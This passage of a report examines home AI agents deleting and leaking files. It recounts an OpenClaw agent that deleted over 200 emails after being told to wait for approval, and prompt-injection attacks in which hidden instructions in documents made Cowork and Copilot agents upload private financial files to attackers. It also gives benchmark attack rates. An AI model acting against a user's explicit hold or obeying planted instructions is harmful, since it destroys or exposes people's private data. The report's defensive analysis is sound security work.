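The safety researcher Yan describes is Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Her agent, OpenClaw, deleted email rather than files, but the same failure could happen in any folder. It had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected her main inbox and told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). It deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was using.

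LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure occurred during "compaction". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. Yue's main inbox was much larger than the test one, and her instruction apparently disappeared when the harness condensed the session. Weeks of successful testing couldn't have revealed this problem if the test inbox was never large enough to trigger compaction.

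Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text in this way, and 38 in which the agent still had the instruction and ignored it. They point out that a better model can't follow an instruction it no longer has. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports that when Yue confronted the agent, it apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise was also text in the same kind of session, so it offered no more protection than her original instruction.

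Yue's case also shows that permissions can be too broad in the actions they allow, as well as in the places they cover. The agent only had to make suggestions, which requires permission to read mail but not to delete it. It stayed within the inbox she had connected, but it was able to delete mail there.

### What would have prevented each loss

The table compares four protections across the five main cases, assuming that the agent caused the loss in both Cursor cases and that each protection worked as intended. "Narrower grant" means the least access the agent needed to do the job.

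| Case | Narrower grant | Clearer prompt | Sandbox around the chosen folder | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photos, Cowork | Unlikely | Probably | No | Yes |
| Erased drive, Antigravity | Yes, outside the project | Probably | Yes, outside the project | Yes |
| Desktop clean-up, Cursor | No | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Prompts during chess, Cursor | Yes, outside the project | Possibly | Yes, outside the project | Yes |
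| Deleted email, OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it covered email |

A narrower grant and a sandbox protect files nearly equally well because the sandbox enforces the grant. The Codex user had added only one folder, but with Full Access on, nothing confined the agent to it. If a sandbox had enforced the grant, the agents in the Antigravity and chess cases could have destroyed very little beyond the project they were working on.

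Neither protection does much for the two desktops. Davidov could have moved the photos elsewhere first, but they were among the files he wanted sorted. The same problem is likely with consumer apps, since their makers advertise them for tidying folders full of personal files.

Clearer prompts could have helped in every case, but only if users kept them on and read them. Tassos had turned his off. In the family photos case, Claude had misidentified the folder as empty, so Davidov would reasonably have approved a prompt based on Claude's description. A prompt based on a check of the disk could have shown that the folder held 15,000 photos. In the Cursor desktop case, even an accurate prompt might have failed if it listed thousands of unfamiliar file names, or if the user had already seen dozens of prompts that afternoon.

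Undo is the only protection that covers all four cases involving files. Davidov recovered the photos because iCloud had kept them, and Tassos lost little because he had a second drive. The two Cursor users had no usable copy and apparently lost everything. The mistakes were similar in size, and the outcome depended on whether another copy existed where the agent couldn't delete it. Davidov was partly lucky, since he hadn't known about the iCloud feature and had only 30 days to find it.

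Undo helps only if somebody notices the damage in time. A missing photo folder or an empty drive is obvious. Damage to the 110 legal documents would have been harder to notice, because a list of changes would have shown a copy of each file with the right name, and a busy person could easily have accepted it. The app would have to compare the copies with the originals before deleting anything, since hardly any user would think to do so. The comparison takes a computer only a moment.

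## Can hidden instructions make an agent leak the files it may read?

Davidov got his wife's photos back because iCloud still had them. If a stranger had copied them instead, no backup could have undone it. The family might not have noticed, because a leak leaves the original file in place and a list of changed files would be empty. Limiting an agent to the folder the user meant to share doesn't prevent leaks, because the agent can leak files from that folder.

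Undo therefore loses the advantage it had against deletions, while review by a second model looks stronger against leaks. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7 percent of artificial attempts to send data out, compared with 17 percent of real cases of overreach. The two sets of cases are too different for a strict comparison, but a plausible reason for the gap is that unwanted leaks are easier to recognize. Hardly anyone who asks for a tidy desktop wants their passport scan sent to an unknown address, but only the user knows whether "tidy" covers deleting an old letter.

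An attacker who wants a particular kind of file can use prompt injection, which was involved in 21 of the 290 public reports. Other leaks are mistakes, such as an agent attaching the wrong file to an email.

### Three conditions that together allow a leak

An attacker can steal a file through prompt injection only if the agent can read private data, reads content from strangers, and can send data out. Removing any one of these capabilities stops the theft. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and used the term when writing about PromptArmor's attack on Cowork.

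Giving an agent access to a folder with one downloaded document in it can provide both the private data and the stranger's content. Suppose someone connects their Downloads folder, which holds a tax return and a PDF timetable from a website. The PDF could contain text that a person can't see but the agent can read. The user has done nothing unusual, and asking the agent to sort the folder gives it a reason to open both files.

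The route by which data can leave is easier to overlook. Email is an obvious route, but a request to a web page can also carry data to whoever runs the page. The table shows which conditions some common connections can meet.

| What the user connects | Private data | Content from strangers | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A folder of their own notes | Yes | No | No |
| The Downloads folder | Yes | Yes | No |
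| Web access | No | Yes | Yes |
| An email account the agent can send from | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user who connects their Downloads folder and turns on web access three months later has met all three conditions, even though neither step looked dangerous.

A single connector can also be enough for a leak. Fortune reports that ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages can search old texts, summarize group chats, draft replies and send messages. The old texts are private, and anyone with the user's phone number can send a new one.

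### How PromptArmor got a file out of Cowork

In the attack that PromptArmor published on January 14, 2026, the user connected a folder of confidential real estate files, including appraisals and loan estimates, and uploaded a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. The document appeared to be a Skill, a set of reusable instructions that tells Claude how to do a particular kind of work, but it also contained instructions hidden from anyone who opened it.

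The user then asked Cowork to analyze the folder using the Skill. Claude read the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. According to PromptArmor, the estimate contained financial figures and personal details, including partial Social Security numbers. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the file.

Cowork didn't ask for approval at any point. The user had already given it access to the folder, and the virtual machine that ran Claude's code was allowed to contact Anthropic. The machine blocked most other internet addresses, which should have made theft difficult, but this couldn't prevent a file from being sent to an attacker's Anthropic account instead of the user's. To notice the theft, a user watching for suspicious behavior would have had to expand the details of a command and understand where it was sending the file.

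PromptArmor ran this attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, it used Opus 4.5, a larger model with better resistance to prompt injection. After a developer uploaded a malicious integration guide, Opus 4.5 sent customer records to an attacker's account. PromptArmor doesn't report how many attempts either attack took, so we can't tell from these results how often they would work.

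Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported the underlying weakness to Anthropic before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says he found it in the Claude chatbot, while Security Boulevard says it was first detected in Claude Code in October 2025. Both say Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it. If so, Anthropic knew files could leak this way when it released Cowork to people it expected to have no programming experience.

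TechNadu reported that Anthropic responded to the disclosure by starting to restrict the virtual machine's access to files. This reduces what an attacker can take, but to close the route PromptArmor used, Anthropic would also have to reject uploads to any account except the user's own. Cowork has changed a great deal since January, so only a new test could show whether the attack still works.

A similar attack worked on a newer model in a different product, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which works in Microsoft 365 with the user's permissions. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that hidden instructions could make it leak financial and personal data because it automatically approved some emails and Teams messages. The attack had a high reported success rate against leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7. PromptArmor has an interest in publicizing such risks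 because it sells a service that monitors them, but Anthropic's acknowledgment supports its account of the flaw in Claude Cowork.

### The flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app

An attacker can also exploit an agent's access without hidden instructions. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, which works on Mac security, discovered a flaw that let malicious software on a Mac take control of the ChatGPT app. The press reported the flaw around the start of October 2026. OpenAI had fixed it in version 26.924.20706 and recorded the fix in its log on September 25, according to Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

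The components of the ChatGPT Mac app check each other's digital signatures to block commands from outside software. Patrick Wardle of Objective-See found that one component accepted unverified commands and could pass them to the main app. An attacker could use this to read the user's full conversation history and make ChatGPT open a browser or other sensitive apps. Clubic's *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions* adds that the attacker could use the user's browser sessions. The user received no alert, because macOS treated the requests as legitimate instructions from OpenAI's app.

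The attack required malware that was already on the Mac, so a hidden instruction in a PDF couldn't have carried it out alone. This makes the flaw less serious than one a stranger could exploit remotely. But ordinary malware may not have permission to read a user's private data, while a hijacked agent app may already have that permission. Wardle compares agents to a building's caretaker, who has the keys to every room. Clubic reports that many users had given the ChatGPT app Full Disk Access and that OpenAI hadn't put the app in Apple's recommended sandbox.

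The app can also create new private data for malware to steal. In August, OpenAI added an optional computer history feature that records what the user clicks and types and summarizes the record on OpenAI's servers. Clubic, citing Cybersecurity News, reports that the summaries are stored on the Mac in unencrypted files that any program running in the user's session can read. A user who keeps the agent out of a folder of medical letters may still have typed much of the same information while the feature was on, and that information could then appear in the summaries.

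Wardle had also found a flaw in the dictation feature of Meta's Muse that could expose a login token. Meta has fixed the flaw. He had reported another problem, with the connection between ChatGPT and Dots, OpenAI's always-on assistant, and OpenAI was still reviewing that problem in early October. OpenAI spokesman Shane Bauer said the company was improving its security practices but needed to move faster.

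### How often prompt injection works in tests

Claude models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark tests indirect prompt injection, where the malicious instruction is in material the agent reads rather than in the user's request. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, based on the results reproduced in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

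| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

The rate on a single attempt was 0.2 percent for Opus 5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers, but also reports that the newer model is more likely to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress by the smaller Haiku 5.5, a successor to the kind of model that PromptArmor first attacked. None of these rates describes Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, which thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

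The same model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without added safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Someone using Cowork's screen control would have badly underestimated the risk by relying on the coding result.

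The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that prompt injection attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios when Anthropic's Opus 5 worked as a browser agent. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Attackers also invent new methods, which no fixed set of scenarios can include. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

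Safeguards outside the model can also help. Anthropic reports that in an earlier browser test, new safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 8.0 to 1.4 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 12.0 to 2.4 percent for Haiku 4.5. The attacker could adapt and had 100 attempts in each environment. These figures are percentages of individual attacks, so they can't be compared with the Gray Swan figures in the table, which measure whether any of 15 attempts succeeded.

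None of these tests measured Cowork, ChatGPT Work or Muse on a folder of someone's personal files. An app's permission rules and network limits might stop an attack that worked on the model, but they might also leave an opening that these tests didn't cover, as Cowork's did in January.

### Why a low rate can still produce leaks

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 5, with a rate of 0.2 percent, that is about 3 percent over 15 attempts. Gray Swan measured 2.0 percent.

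Repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed, but less so than if the attempts were independent, and the gap grows with the number of attempts. In an earlier Gray Swan test, a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independent attempts would have reached 99 percent within 100. Presumably some tasks were easy to attack, while almost every attack failed on others.

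If an agent reads the user's inbox every morning, a stranger can try 15 times to give it hidden instructions by sending 15 emails, without persuading the user to open any suspicious files. An attacker can also spread one document widely. If 10,000 people gave it to agents that each had a 0.2 percent chance of following its instructions, about 20 agents would follow them. To leak anything, those agents would still need access to private data and a way to send it out, but the attacker wouldn't need to know in advance which users had provided both.

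Attackers can also test hidden instructions on their own accounts, because anyone can subscribe to these apps. They could discard the versions that fail and send victims only one that has worked several times. The success rate for a single attempt may therefore understate the danger from a patient attacker. But most files contain no attack, so opening 1,000 ordinary documents doesn't expose a user to 1,000 attempts. These benchmarks don't measure how often people's files contain such instructions, which matters as much as how often the instructions work.

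### Demonstrations and confirmed thefts

PromptArmor's Cowork attack was a demonstration with a staged victim. Infobae reports no confirmed victims of the ChatGPT flaw and no evidence that anyone exploited it before the fix. The 290 reports don't provide a count of thefts from consumers, because their cases of harm include researchers' demonstrations and could include accidental leaks.

The incident with Muse and Jason Aten involved a real person's private messages, but the dispute was over what Meta's own app had permission to read. Nobody has suggested that an outside attacker took the messages.

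The lack of a confirmed victim in these cases is only weak evidence that consumers are safe, because people are less likely to notice and report a leak than a lost folder of photos. Someone whose loan estimate leaks may not find out until a criminal applies for credit in their name months later, if they find out at all, and would have little reason to suspect a document they once gave to an agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* describes an attack, discovered by the security group Check Point Research, that could take sensitive data from ChatGPT without the user's knowledge. It combined prompt injection with a hidden channel in the system that computers use to look up web addresses. OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, 2026.

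The companies that run these agents are better placed to look for thefts because they record at least some of the agents' actions. In the Cowork demonstration, the stolen file went to an account on Anthropic's own service. A company could search for uploads from one customer's session to another customer's account and publish how many it found.

### Which protections stop data from leaving

Network limits are the most direct protection against leaks because they can block a transfer even when the agent is trying to make it. But they have to cover every route by which data can leave. For example, the limits that Cowork users can set don't cover connectors, and the January attack went through an address that the virtual machine allowed. If anyone can open an account with a service, the limit has to restrict which accounts can be used as well as which addresses.

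User approval helps only if sending the data triggers a permission prompt. A newcomer can understand a prompt that says the agent is about to email a loan estimate to an unfamiliar address, and so has a chance to stop the leak. Automatic approval removed that chance in the Copilot Cowork leak. A prompt is less useful when the agent has already copied the private data into a file with a harmless name, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

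Auto-review can check a transfer without waiting for the user. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the contents of files, so instructions hidden in a PDF can't influence it directly. It still has to recognize a leak from the command and its destination, and the January attack would probably have been hard to catch because the destination was Anthropic's own service.

Operating-system controls mainly limit what an agent can leak. With the new macOS settings, a user could keep an agent out of their mail and messages, even if a hidden instruction directed it to read them. But once an app has permission to read a file, these settings don't control where it sends the contents. Giving an agent access to fewer folders has the same benefit and limitation. PromptArmor's attack could take a loan estimate because the folder the user wanted analyzed was full of them.

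Undoing an agent's action can't retrieve a leaked file. A mail connector that can write drafts but not send them would keep the message in the user's account until the user had read it.

For many household jobs, an app could block the connections an agent might use to leak files. Tidying a desktop requires no email account or web access, only a connection to the company that runs the model. The app could switch off everything else when the task starts, restrict the model connection to the user's own account, and ask before restoring web access or a connector. A hidden instruction in a downloaded PDF might still make the agent rename or delete files, but the agent would have no way to send a passport scan to a stranger.
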